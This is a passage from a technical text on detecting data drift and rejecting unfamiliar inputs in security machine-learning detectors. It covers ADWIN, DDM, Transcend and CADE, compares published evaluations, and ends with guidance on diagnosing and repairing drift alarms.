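With the methods described so far, someone must choose how much recent data to compare. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts this automatically. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so users would not have to guess how fast their data change.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and adds each new one. It then considers ways to split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. In the basic version, for values between 0 and 1, it reports drift if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

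ε = √( (1/(2m)) × ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) ), where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Lowering the setting δ makes ADWIN less sensitive, which reduces false alarms. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks when ADWIN detects a change and discards the older data.

Suppose the window holds 2,000 scores with an average of 0.10, and new scores then average 0.20. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 new scores, ε is 0.108, so the difference of 0.10 is still too small. After about 1,300 new scores, ε falls below 0.10 and ADWIN reports drift. It would detect a larger change after fewer scores.

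Many drift monitors work only on error rates, which require labels. ADWIN also accepts other numbers, as *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) points out, so a team can apply it to model scores or hourly alert counts. But ADWIN compares averages, and a tenfold rise in very rare high scores hardly changes the average. The share of events above the detector's threshold is a better input.

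### Error rates and the Drift Detection Method

The most direct evidence of harm is a rising error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), presented the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which updates the error rate each time the true label of a decision arrives. After i labelled decisions with error rate p, the standard deviation of that rate is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

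DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when the current p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. It then trains a new model on only the examples that arrived after the warning. If p + s falls again before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

A detector that made 50 errors in its first 1,000 labelled decisions has an error rate of 0.05 and an s of 0.0069, so its warning level is 0.064 and its drift level is 0.071. If it then starts to err 15% of the time, DDM gives a warning after about 70 more labels and signals drift after about 160. The new model would have only about 90 examples to learn from.

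Gama and colleagues tested DDM mainly on artificial data in which half the examples belonged to each class and every label arrived immediately after the decision. Neither condition holds for intrusion detection. If a detector began to miss all 100 attacks among 10 million events, its overall error rate would rise by at most 0.001 percentage points. Analysts also label few events other than alerts. A team can still use DDM on analysts' verdicts on alerts, counting each false alert as an error, but this tracks only precision and not missed attacks.

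Evidence about DDM's false alarms is mixed. Gama and colleagues ran it with a decision tree on census data that should have been stable, and it never signaled drift. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) reports alarms in 80% of runs with DDM at default settings on artificial data without any change. The paper's aggregate figures were 65% for DDM and 18% for ADWIN. A team should therefore measure a monitor's false alarm rate on the team's own data.

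### Why significance is a poor alarm at high volume

A statistical test measures how unlikely a difference would be if nothing had changed. With enough data, even a trivial difference is very unlikely to arise by chance. For two days of 10 million events each, the KS test's threshold at the 5% level is 1.36 × √(2/10,000,000), or about 0.0006. A rise in the share of sessions under ten minutes from 30.0% to 30.1% would therefore trigger a warning, even though the change is too small to matter to an analyst.

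The same test would miss the tenfold rise in false positives described above. That rise moves only 0.009% of events across the threshold. The resulting gap in the score distribution is 0.00009, far below the limit. A direct count of alerts makes the change obvious.

Drift monitors reveal little about attacks in ordinary telemetry. A new technique that produces 50 events among 10 million hardly affects any overall distribution, so in practice these monitors mostly detect benign shift. They are more informative about attacks in a queue of suspicious files, where malware may be a tenth of the samples or more.

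### Many tests and regular cycles

Running more tests produces more false warnings. A team that checks 200 stable features at the 5% level each day should expect about ten false warnings daily. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.00025 per feature. This limits the chance of any false warning to about 5% a day, or about 18 false warnings a year. Trivial differences can still trigger warnings, because with 10 million events a day, the correction raises the KS limit only from a gap of 0.06 percentage points to 0.09.

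Singh concluded that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without it for the KS test and MMD at every sample size. The uncorrected KS test had false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days, so the software may have applied a correction in both cases.

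Features also tend to change together. A new version of a login service might alter 30 features at once and produce 30 warnings with one cause. Grouping warnings by data source and start time lets analysts investigate them as one incident.

Regular cycles also cause false warnings. Staff log in in the morning and back up files at night, so a test that compares the last hour with the previous day may warn every morning. ADWIN would drop the night's data after work begins and the day's data after work ends. Comparing Monday from 9 to 10 a.m. with the same hour on earlier Mondays avoids this, though each week then adds only one comparable hour. Month-end accounting, public holidays and scheduled software updates need similar treatment.

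Setting a drift monitor's warning levels on shuffled data, which loses its time order, can cause many false alarms. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set warning levels this way, ran the monitors on the same kind of data in its real order, and found false alarm rates between 68% and 99%. Some of the excess false alarms came from dependence between records close together in time, and the rest came from real changes in the data other than the one the monitors were meant to detect. Setting the warning levels on data in its real order removed the false alarms, but the monitors then detected almost none of the deliberately introduced errors.

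### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A change in inputs matters only if it affects the model's decisions. If a company replaces all its laptops, the device model in every login record changes, but a detector that gives that feature little weight will score the logins much as before. Oda simulated a change in inputs that left the correct answers the same. Retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896.

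The correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a test on loan data in which the researchers changed only the labels. PSI, the KS test and every other label-free measure gave exactly the same readings as before, because none of them used the labels. The same problem arises when an organisation bans a remote-access tool it used to allow.

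With labels, a monitor can separate the two cases. Oda's monitor trains one classifier to tell reference events from current ones by their features alone, and another that also uses their labels. If the labels make the periods easier to tell apart, the relation between features and labels has changed. The monitor made no errors in 40 artificial runs, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Delaying the labels by 1,000 events delayed detection of changes in this relation by the same amount, but did not delay detection of changes in the inputs.

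A test on a company network shows that the size of a drift signal can be only weakly related to the harm the drift causes. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presented DriftXpert, a network intrusion detector that monitors its internal representation of traffic, which is the set of numbers its neural network computes from each input. DriftXpert groups historical traffic into clusters and measures each sample's distance from the centre of its cluster. A sample is an outlier if this distance exceeds the historical average by more than α standard deviations. The outlier ratio is the share of outliers in recent traffic divided by the share in historical traffic.

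The researchers collected traffic to a large company's public services over several months in early 2026. In the most affected cluster, 18.7% of new samples were outliers (1,926 of 10,326), 20.4 times the historical rate of 0.9% (39 of 4,265).

The model trained only on the historical data still worked fairly well on the new traffic. Its recall for attacks fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, while its false positive rate improved from 3.3% to 1.6%. This was a much smaller failure than a twentyfold rise in outliers would suggest. Updating the model was still worthwhile, because it raised recall to 98.1%.

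On one artificial split of the public dataset CICIDS-2018, Zha and colleagues considered only one outlier ratio meaningful, and it was 5.6. The old model's recall for attacks on that split fell from almost 100% to almost zero. This loss was far greater than the one seen with the larger ratio, so a team can't use the ratio to decide how urgent a repair is.

Two choices also favoured a figure as high as 20.4. Zha and colleagues set α to 3.5 because the outlier ratio peaked there, and they reported the cluster with the most drift. They did not report the ratio between two months without meaningful drift, which a team would need to choose a warning level. Elsewhere they counted only 1,357 of 42,875 flows in the second month as drifted, fewer than the outliers in that one cluster, so the two counts must use different samples or definitions.

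### Monitors as triggers for retraining

Even an imperfect monitor could save work if it showed when to retrain. In August 2026, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* compared three monitors for this purpose. The researchers used 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware, dated from 2005 to 2020, to train classifiers to tell one family from another. They sorted the samples of the family under study by date and divided them into batches of 50.

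- **One-class SVM.** This model draws a boundary around most of the samples in a batch. The monitor reports drift when the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it changes by more than a set amount in the next batch.
- **K-means.** The monitor clusters two neighbouring batches together and measures how well separated the clusters are. It then moves forward by one batch, repeats the measurement, and reports drift if the result changes sharply.
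- **MMD.** The monitor compares each batch with the one before and reports drift when the p-value is low enough.

The table shows average results for a small neural network. Each monitor uses a mid-range setting from those with the best trade-offs.

| Retraining policy | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| When MMD reports drift | 93.8% | 69% |
| When k-means reports drift | 94.8% | 58% |
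| When the one-class SVM reports drift | 94.9% | 65% |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |

The one-class SVM was also the fastest to run, because it needs refitting only after it reports drift. An earlier study, *Cluster analysis and concept drift detection in malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025), found that the k-means method came within 0.5% of the accuracy of constant retraining on average.

These results show that a classifier need not learn from every batch, but not that the monitors chose good moments to retrain. The one-class SVM triggered retraining at about a third of the batches. It would add nothing if retraining at every third batch worked as well, and the researchers did not test such a fixed schedule.

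The experiment was also easier than real malware detection. It had no benign software, and the comparison family never changed. The researchers trained each new model on the first 30 samples of a batch, with correct labels available immediately, and tested it on the other 20. They also tuned the classifiers on the test samples and described the resulting accuracy as an upper bound.

### Comparing decision rules across periods

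Changes in what a model learns might be more informative than changes in the data. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (April 2026), Kalný, Jureček and Stamp trained a new decision tree on each two-month period of Windows malware data and compared the trees' rules.

The researchers measured how much each tree relied on each feature. If a rule has three conditions and two concern a file's entropy (how random its bytes look), entropy gets two thirds of a point from that rule. They added up each tree's points for each feature to get a profile, and used the correlation between two profiles to measure how similar the trees' rules were. They then checked whether this similarity was related to the change in accuracy in the next period.

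When the trees separated one malware family from another, the average correlation with the change in accuracy was 0.419, but it ranged from 0.09 to 0.81 across families. When they separated malware from benign files, which is a detector's usual job, no measure was reliable. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. With two-week periods, the best average correlation in this task was only 0.109, perhaps because the rules change slowly and small samples add noise.

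Even 0.419 is probably too high, because it was the best result among many measures and each correlation used only a few periods. The method also needs labels for every period. Its main advantage is that an analyst can read the rules to see which features have gained or lost importance. Kalný and colleagues suggested combining it with monitors that check individual samples, since the two kinds did well on different pairs of families.

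### Choosing the reference, window and warning level

The reference period should cover several whole weeks in which the detector worked acceptably and no major incident was under way. Held-out data are best for comparing scores, because models often overfit their training data.

A team needs to compare current data with both a fixed reference and a recent one. If remote logins grow by 2% a week, a comparison with the previous week only ever shows a 2% change, but after a year weekly logins are 2.8 times their starting level. The fixed reference reveals this slow growth, and the previous week's data help the team find when a sudden change began.

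The window must be long enough to hold a useful number of events. The team from the previous section receives about 20 false alerts a day. If alerts arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 40 alerts in a day would be a clear sign of change. An hourly count would average less than one, which is too few for a useful comparison. The team can get an earlier signal by also counting events that score just below the threshold. If 2,000 events a day normally exceed a lower score, a rise of 10% stands out within a day.

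The team can set the warning level by replaying past data in time order. It calculates the monitor's daily value for, say, 180 days on which the detector worked well, and picks the level that only two of those days exceeded, which gives about one false warning a quarter. To test that level, the team replays a known bad period, such as the week after a disruptive release, or adds artificial changes to healthy data. If a doubling of false alerts doesn't produce a warning within a day, the level is too high or the monitor is tracking the wrong quantity.

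The plan below is an invented starting point for that team.

| Signal | Reference | Window | When to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | Same weekday in the past eight weeks | One day | More than 40 or fewer than 5 |
| Events scoring just below the threshold | Same weekday in the past eight weeks | One day | More than 10% above or below normal |
| Distribution of each important feature | Eight fixed weeks of healthy data | One week | A larger gap than in nearly all healthy weeks |
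| Share of alerts that analysts judge false | Verdicts since the last model release | Updated with each verdict | DDM's warning and drift levels |

The lower limit on alerts matters as much as the upper one, because a detector that has lost a data source may stop producing alerts. After a warning, the team should keep the old reference until somebody has explained the change. If the software resets the reference automatically, the new pattern becomes the reference and the warnings stop, even if the detector is still missing attacks.

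## Setting aside inputs the model should not judge

With rejection, the software withholds the model's prediction when an input is unlike the training data and sends the input to a person or another tool. Rejection works on one input at a time, whereas drift monitors compare data from whole periods. It mainly suits supervised classifiers, because an anomaly detector already raises an alert about unfamiliar inputs.

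### Why a classifier's confidence can mislead

The simplest approach is to reject an input when the classifier is unsure of its verdict. A neural network usually computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class i) = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, and with two classes they depend only on the difference between the scores. If a file scores 10 for malicious and 6 for benign, softmax gives a 98% probability that it is malicious. A file that scores −6 for malicious and −10 for benign gets the same 98%, even if those low scores mean it matches neither class well.

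Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) explained in *CADE* that a classifier's predicted probability measures only how well a sample fits one class relative to the others. A sample from a new malware family can get a high probability for the wrong class, because the classifier has no option to reject all the classes it knows. Their system, also called CADE, and an earlier one, Transcend, instead compare a sample with the known members of a class.

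### Transcend's p-values

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) adapted ideas from conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Barbero and colleagues later worked out the theory behind Transcend and built a faster version, Transcendent.

Both systems start with a nonconformity measure, a function that scores how unusual an example z is compared with a group B of earlier examples:

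A(B, z) = d(ẑ(B), z)

Here ẑ(B) summarises the group, for example by its average, and d is a distance. Engineers can choose a measure that suits their classifier. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the measure can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict. For a linear classifier such as DREBIN, it can be the negative distance from the decision boundary, so that samples near the boundary count as the most unusual. This measure shares a weakness with softmax, because a strange sample far from the boundary will look typical.

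The p-value for a class is the share of its known members that are at least as unusual as the new sample. Suppose a classifier labels a new app benign, and 12 of 1,000 known benign apps are at least as unusual. The p-value for the benign class is 12/1,000, or 0.012. Suppose the same calculation for the malicious class gives 0.30. Transcend derives two numbers from these p-values:

- **Credibility** is the p-value for the predicted class, here 0.012. A low value means that the app looks unlike the class the classifier chose.
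- **Confidence** is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes, here 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. A low value means that another class also fits. This is a different quantity from softmax confidence.

In this example, the app fits the malicious class better than the benign class the model predicted. This can happen if benign apps form a tight cluster and malicious apps are widely spread. An app can then be closer to the benign centre but still be far more unusual for a benign app than for a malicious one. With a credibility threshold of 0.05 for the benign class, Transcend would reject the verdict.

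Transcend cannot offer the guarantee that conformal prediction does. According to *Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, a 95% prediction region is valid for any distribution of data and any nonconformity measure, provided the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift violates this assumption, so Barbero and colleagues treat low credibility as a sign that it has failed. After drift, a p-value can still indicate that a sample is unusual, but it no longer limits how often the classifier will be wrong.

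Even if nothing has changed, about 5% of a class's ordinary members will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. A threshold of 0.05 rejects these familiar samples, which sets a minimum workload for handling rejections.

### Thresholds and computing time

Transcendent sets a separate credibility threshold for each class, using calibration samples with known labels. Barbero and colleagues searched for the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score on accepted samples while rejecting fewer than 15%. Trying 10,000 random combinations worked as well as a systematic search of 1.3 million. An organisation with few analysts can instead minimise rejections while requiring a minimum F1 score. When Barbero and colleagues did this with a minimum of 0.8 on the calibration data, rejections later stayed below 10%, but the F1 score on accepted apps gradually fell.

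The original Transcend was too slow for large datasets. It computed a p-value for each training sample by removing that sample and retraining the classifier on the rest. In Barbero and colleagues' main experiment, each training run took about 10 minutes, so they estimated that the whole procedure would take 1.9 years of processor time.

Transcendent offers two faster procedures. The inductive version divides the training data once, trains on one part and computes p-values on the other. It took 11.5 processor hours, but its quality depends on how the data happens to be split. The cross-conformal version divides the data into ten parts and trains ten models, each leaving out a different part for calibration. It accepts a verdict if more than half of the models do. This took about 36 processor hours, though the ten models can run at the same time.

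The evaluation used about 259,000 Android apps, with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next four years. The table gives the area under time (AUT) for F1.

| Version | No rejection | Accepted apps, using credibility | Accepted apps, using the classifier's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Adding a confidence threshold raised the inductive version's score from 0.76 to 0.89 but hardly changed the other version's. These tests were harder than the original ones, for which Jordaney and colleagues had combined two separate Android datasets. Combining them made old and new apps differ much more sharply than they do under natural drift.

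Rejected apps had an F1 score of zero in the inductive version, which shows that the classifier would have missed every malicious app in that group. Barbero and colleagues concluded that it would have misjudged all the rejected apps, but that doesn't follow, because F1 ignores benign apps that a classifier correctly clears. The group could contain thousands of them and still score zero.

### CADE's distance score

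CADE learns its own measure of distance. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses each sample into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the sample from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a "contrastive" term for pairs of samples:

(1 − y) × d² + y × max(0, m − d)²

Here d is the distance between the two compressed samples, and y is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. The first part pulls members of the same class together, and the second pushes members of different classes away from each other until they are at least m apart. After training, each class should form a tight group.

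CADE then scores a new sample in four steps:

1. It finds the centre of each class i by averaging the class's compressed training samples.
2. It measures how far each training sample is from its class centre and takes the median, d̃_i. It also computes MAD_i, the median absolute deviation, which is a constant times the median of |d − d̃_i| and describes how much those distances vary.
3. It measures the new sample's distance d_i to each centre and computes A_i = |d_i − d̃_i| / MAD_i.
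4. It takes the smallest A_i as the drift score and flags the sample if the score exceeds 3.5.

Suppose a new sample is 4.0 from the centre of class 1, where the median distance is 2.0 and the MAD is 0.4. Its score for that class is (4.0 − 2.0)/0.4 = 5. If its score for class 2 is 6, the drift score is the lower of the two, 5, and CADE flags the sample. Dividing by the MAD allows more distance in a loosely grouped class. Because the formula uses an absolute value, CADE can also flag a sample that is unusually close to a centre. At a distance of 0.2 from the centre of class 1, the score for that class would be |0.2 − 2.0|/0.4 = 4.5.

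CADE explains a flagged sample by replacing some of its feature values with those of the training sample nearest to the centre of the closest class. It searches for a small set of features whose replacement moves the flagged sample as close as possible to that centre. For one sample from the Android malware family FakeDoc, CADE picked 42 of more than 1,000 features. Many concerned reading and sending text messages, which is consistent with FakeDoc signing victims up to paid text services. Across all FakeDoc samples, replacing the chosen features reduced the average distance to the centre from 5.4 to 0.07. The method worked less well on a network attack, where the distance fell from 11.7 to 2.3.

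In their main tests, Yang and colleagues left one malware family or attack type out of training and checked whether CADE could detect it. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96 on both Android malware and network traffic, while Transcend scored 0.80 on the malware and 0.65 on the traffic. However, Yang and colleagues had based Transcend's nonconformity measure on softmax probabilities, and Barbero and colleagues objected that the comparison also omitted Transcend's thresholds.

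A more varied test used Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon. With 10 families in training and 160 new ones in the test data, CADE's F1 score was 0.95. With 15 families in training, it was 0.87, because CADE found only 80% of the samples from new families, down from 94%. Most of its false alarms were new variants of known families. The test counted these as errors, but an analyst might well want to see them.

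### Later comparisons

These experiments mostly measured how well CADE detected an unfamiliar family. An organisation also needs to know whether rejection catches the classifier's mistakes. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested this with 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained classifiers on the 2021 apps and updated each one every month with 400 new labels. Each month they set a rejection threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months.

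The table shows results for 7 of the 16 combinations of classifier and score, averaged over 30 months. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. The rows for Transcendent use its cross-conformal version. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier and rejection score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Share of errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | Share of apps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
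| DeepDrebin, softmax | 38.5 | 31.1 | 30.3 | 9.9 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent | 38.4 | 45.4 | 26.7 | 11.4 |
| DREBIN, distance from boundary | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.7 | 10.1 |
| DREBIN, Transcendent | 32.2 | 38.2 | 27.2 | 9.9 |
| CADE, distance score | 38.3 | 42.5 | 18.0 | 12.7 |
| CADE, softmax | 38.3 | 2.7 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| DRMD | 43.5 | 43.6 | 30.6 | 10.3 |

For every method, the 400 most uncertain apps included less than a third of a month's errors, while 400 apps chosen at random would have included about 12%. DeepDrebin's plain softmax confidence ranked errors best overall, and CADE's distance score ranked them worst. Of the 1% of apps that CADE's distance score rated most typical, 16.8% were misclassified, about twice the usual error rate.

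The argument against softmax holds for samples unlike anything in training, but many errors on real Android apps involve samples that look familiar. Herzog and colleagues found that CADE's errors were concentrated at distances typical of the training data. Malware whose features match those of benign apps resembles that data, so no measure of unfamiliarity will flag it. The comparison was also a harder task for CADE than detecting new malware families, its main purpose.

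Transcendent seems to do better in the F1 columns, having raised F1 on accepted apps by 6 to 7 points in all four versions tested. Rejection lowered F1 for 9 of the 16 combinations. This is partly because of what F1 counts. If 1,000 apps include 100 malicious ones, and a classifier catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 20 benign apps, its F1 score is 0.67.

- If the software rejects 100 apps that the classifier had cleared, 20 of them malicious, F1 on the rest rises to 0.75.
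- If it rejects 100 borderline apps, including 30 correctly caught, 10 missed and 10 wrongly flagged, F1 falls to 0.60.

Both choices remove 20 errors. The second also removes 30 correct detections, and F1 penalises that.

This helps reconcile the results with Barbero and colleagues' finding that p-values worked far better than probabilities. They judged the methods by F1 on accepted apps, and Transcendent still does well on that measure. It ranked errors about as well as the underlying classifier did. When the nonconformity measure is the classifier's distance from the boundary, p-values keep the order of samples within each predicted class and change only how samples in one class rank against those in the other.

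Neither system stopped the decline over time. Every classifier lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month, and Transcendent's ability to separate errors from correct verdicts fell faster than that of its underlying classifiers. On three older Android datasets, the decline was mild or absent, and rejection helped more often. Results from those datasets may therefore have made rejection look more dependable than it is on recent apps.

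DRMD, a newer system, uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to classify and reject inputs at the same time. *DRMD* (2025) reports an average AUT gain of 14.5 points over other methods when rejection is allowed, with a standard deviation of 12.9. In Herzog and colleagues' comparison, the system had the highest F1 score on all apps, but rejection added only 0.1 points.

Barbero and colleagues also suggested treating a rising rejection rate as a signal to retrain. Kalný and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell Windows malware families apart. The rejection rate's average correlation with the change in accuracy was 0.23 for the inductive version of Transcendent and −0.08 for the cross-conformal version. These correlations are too weak for a team to rely on that signal alone.

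### Unfamiliar network traffic

Machine-learning researchers in other fields have developed many tests for "out-of-distribution" inputs, which differ markedly from the training data. Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, tried six of them on network flows. They trained a neural network on benign traffic and three types of attack, then measured how much traffic from other attacks each test rejected. They set each test's threshold to reject 5% of familiar traffic and repeated the experiment with three different sets of training attacks.

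| Test | What it measures | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Highest class probability | 34% | 65% | 61% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | How much the probability varies when parts of the network are switched off at random | 48% | 65% | 67% |
| ODIN | Probability after a small change to the input | 21% | 51% | 58% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to a class, allowing for its shape | 21% | 32% | 33% |
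| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the 25th-closest training flow | 84% | 60% | 65% |
| Silhouette | Fit to one class centre compared with the others | 10% | 25% | 18% |

Nearest neighbours did best on average, but no test was reliable for every attack. With the first training set, nearest neighbours rejected all the traffic from password guessing over SSH but only 1% of the traffic from one denial-of-service attack. ODIN and the Mahalanobis test rejected all the traffic from that denial-of-service attack. Both had done well on images, and Corsini and Yang suspected that the small, uniform changes these two tests make to the input suit pixels better than network features, which have very different ranges.

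Because the tests missed different attacks, combining them caught more. Rejecting a flow whenever any of 12 versions flagged it caught between 93% and 99% of unknown attack traffic, but it also raised the share of benign traffic rejected from 5% to as much as 36%. A combination of three tests caught almost as much and halved the false positives.

These figures leave out "infiltration" attacks, which neither the classifier nor the tests could identify well from the 20 features used. The combinations also rejected nearly all attack traffic from a second dataset, including attack types the classifier had been trained on. The tests may have been responding only to the change of computer network. If so, a routine migration could make ordinary traffic look unfamiliar too.

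Even the 5% setting is unworkable on raw events. The organisation in the earlier test plan has about 2 million benign events a day, so a 5% rejection rate would mean 100,000 rejections a day. Rejection is more practical for a queue of suspicious files, or for alerts that another detector has already selected.

### Who examines the rest

Barbero and colleagues cited an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Their system rejected about 26 apps a day, so such a company could examine them all if it had no other labelling work. But the number of rejections depends on both the threshold and how many apps arrive. A company that received five times as many apps would have about 130 rejections a day. If it examined 80 of them, its backlog would grow by 50 a day and reach 1,500 after a month, which is almost 19 days of work.

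A threshold also doesn't guarantee a steady workload. In one of Herzog and colleagues' tests, the target was 400 rejections a month, but CADE with softmax scores averaged 706 and ranged from 33 to 2,216. In their main test, this combination sometimes accepted fewer than 20 apps in a month. Most other methods rejected fewer than the target, and the gap usually widened over time. A team that needs a firm limit can rank the day's inputs and send analysts only the top 80, but it also needs a rule for the rest.

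| What happens to unexamined inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Hold them until someone is free | Staff wait for legitimate files |
| Block them | New but harmless software stops working |
| Let them through | Some attacks succeed |
| Send them to a sandbox or second model | More computing time, and some will remain unresolved |

The response can also vary with the risk. Barbero and colleagues gave the example of a detector that flags fake online accounts. If the software accepts the detector's verdict, the account's owner must prove their identity. If the software rejects the verdict, the owner only has to solve a simple puzzle at the next login.

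Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, proposed ranking files by how likely they are to be malicious and adding a rejection flag that recommends manual review without changing a file's rank. This prevents many harmless but unfamiliar files from pushing likely malware down the queue, but an unfamiliar file with a low score may never reach an analyst. Yang and colleagues suggested grouping similar rejected samples so that analysts can examine a few from each group, which would help when one new program causes hundreds of rejections.

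A higher F1 score on accepted inputs does not account for any of this work. In the example above, rejecting 100 cleared apps raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.75 without changing the classifier. If analysts correctly judge all 100, they find the 20 malicious ones, and the organisation catches 80 of the 100 malicious apps instead of 60. If they have time to review only 40, chosen at random, they find about 8. F1 on accepted apps is 0.75 in both cases, and would be the same if analysts reviewed none of the rejected apps.

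A team should therefore test the classifier, the rejection rule and the analysts together. It can count the attacks caught, the harmless files delayed and the analyst hours spent, then compare the results with those from spending the same hours on ordinary alerts. Analysts should also check a small random sample of accepted inputs, because confident mistakes never enter the rejection queue. Attackers may cause some of these mistakes deliberately. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks meant to get malware past both a classifier and CADE or Transcendent.

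## Finding the cause of a drift alarm and choosing a repair

A drift alarm or a growing queue of rejected inputs shows that the data have changed, but not why. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine-learning systems, drift tests often cannot distinguish a parsing error from an outside change such as a seasonal pattern.

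The wrong repair can make things worse. Suppose renaming a field causes a login detector's distance feature to fill with zeros, and engineers respond by retraining the model on data that contains no real distances. After engineers fix the field, a supervised classifier will still ignore distance, and an anomaly detector may flag every login from outside the usual location.

### From the alarm to a likely cause

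Engineers check the data pipeline first, because every later check depends on its output. They trace a few raw log lines from before and after the alarm through to the features. If people still log in from the same places but the distance feature has dropped to zero, the fault is in the pipeline.

If the pipeline is sound, the team plots the alerts hour by hour to find when the shift began. It then looks up that time in the change log, the organisation's record of releases, migrations and new settings. A match in time is weak evidence on its own, because an organisation that makes 24 changes a day will, on average, have made two in the two hours before any alarm.

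If a software release caused the shift, only the machines that received it should be affected. The team can test this by splitting the data by site, software version and user group. In an invented example, an organisation has 9,500 servers, half in Leeds and half in Porto. Alerts rise from 190 to about 1,090 a day just after half the servers in each office receive a new version of a backup program.

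| Office | Daily alerts per 100 servers, old version | Daily alerts per 100 servers, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 2 | 20 |
| Porto | 2 | 22 |

The increase occurs wherever the new version is installed, regardless of office. If the new version had been installed only in Leeds, the team could not have told from the figures whether the version or the office was the cause. They would have had to restore the old version on a few servers in Leeds and see whether those servers' alerts stopped.

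Sometimes the mix of groups has changed while each group behaves as it did before. If developers set off 5 alerts per 100 people a day and other staff set off 1, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 2.6 when developers grow from 10% to 40% of the workforce.

The review of machine-learning operations describes a way to automate part of this search. Engineers draw a map of which parts of the system and its surroundings affect which others. After a drift alarm, software traces the shift to its likely source using Shapley values, which divide a total among the factors that contributed to it. The software cannot find a cause that the engineers left off the map.

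The team then reads individual events from the part of the data that shifted. A few events from each group of similar alerts, plus some picked at random, make a better sample than the highest-scoring alerts alone, because extreme cases may not be typical.

### Ruling out an attack

New activity may be harmful even when it has a plausible innocent cause. In login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Han and colleagues found a user who logged in to 45 destinations in one week, 362 two weeks later, and 42 two weeks after that. They treated this as a new but legitimate pattern. An intruder using a stolen password to move between machines could leave a similar record, so someone has to ask the account's owner about the logins through a channel other than that account.

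The speed of a change does not reliably indicate its cause. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and its partners treat drift and poisoned data as separate risks in their guidance on AI data security. CPO Magazine reported that the guidance associates drift with a slow loss of accuracy and poisoning with sharp spikes. But a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), describes drift as gradual or sudden. A routine software update can change the data overnight, and an attacker who adds a little bad data each week can cause a slow decline.

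Spot checks cannot clear a whole batch of alerts. If analysts pick 30 of the 900 extra alerts at random and find all of them harmless, almost 10% of the 900 could still be attacks, or about 85 a day. The analysts need evidence that covers every alert, such as proof that the activity behind each one came from the genuine backup program, ran under its usual account, and sent files only to the organisation's own storage. Alerts that fail any of these tests should stay open, and their events should stay out of the training data.

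### Matching the repair to the cause

| What the team finds | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A renamed field, reworded message or lost log source | Mend the parser or collector, then score the affected events again | Attacks from the faulty period stay hidden if nobody scores those events again |
| All scores have moved, but attacks still score above normal activity | Reset the threshold | The detector misses more attacks if the two groups now overlap |
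| One known program or task causes the alerts | Add a narrow exception with an end date | Attackers can imitate the excepted activity |
| Normal activity or malware has changed widely and for good | Retrain on checked data | The new model may accept attacks or lose older knowledge |
| Known attacks no longer score above normal activity, and no repair is ready | Withdraw the model and rely on rules or other tools | Some attacks have no other detector |

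A new threshold helps only if the model still ranks attacks above ordinary events. Yu and colleagues tested detectors after a change of container runtime and found that only some of them still did.

### What a higher threshold costs

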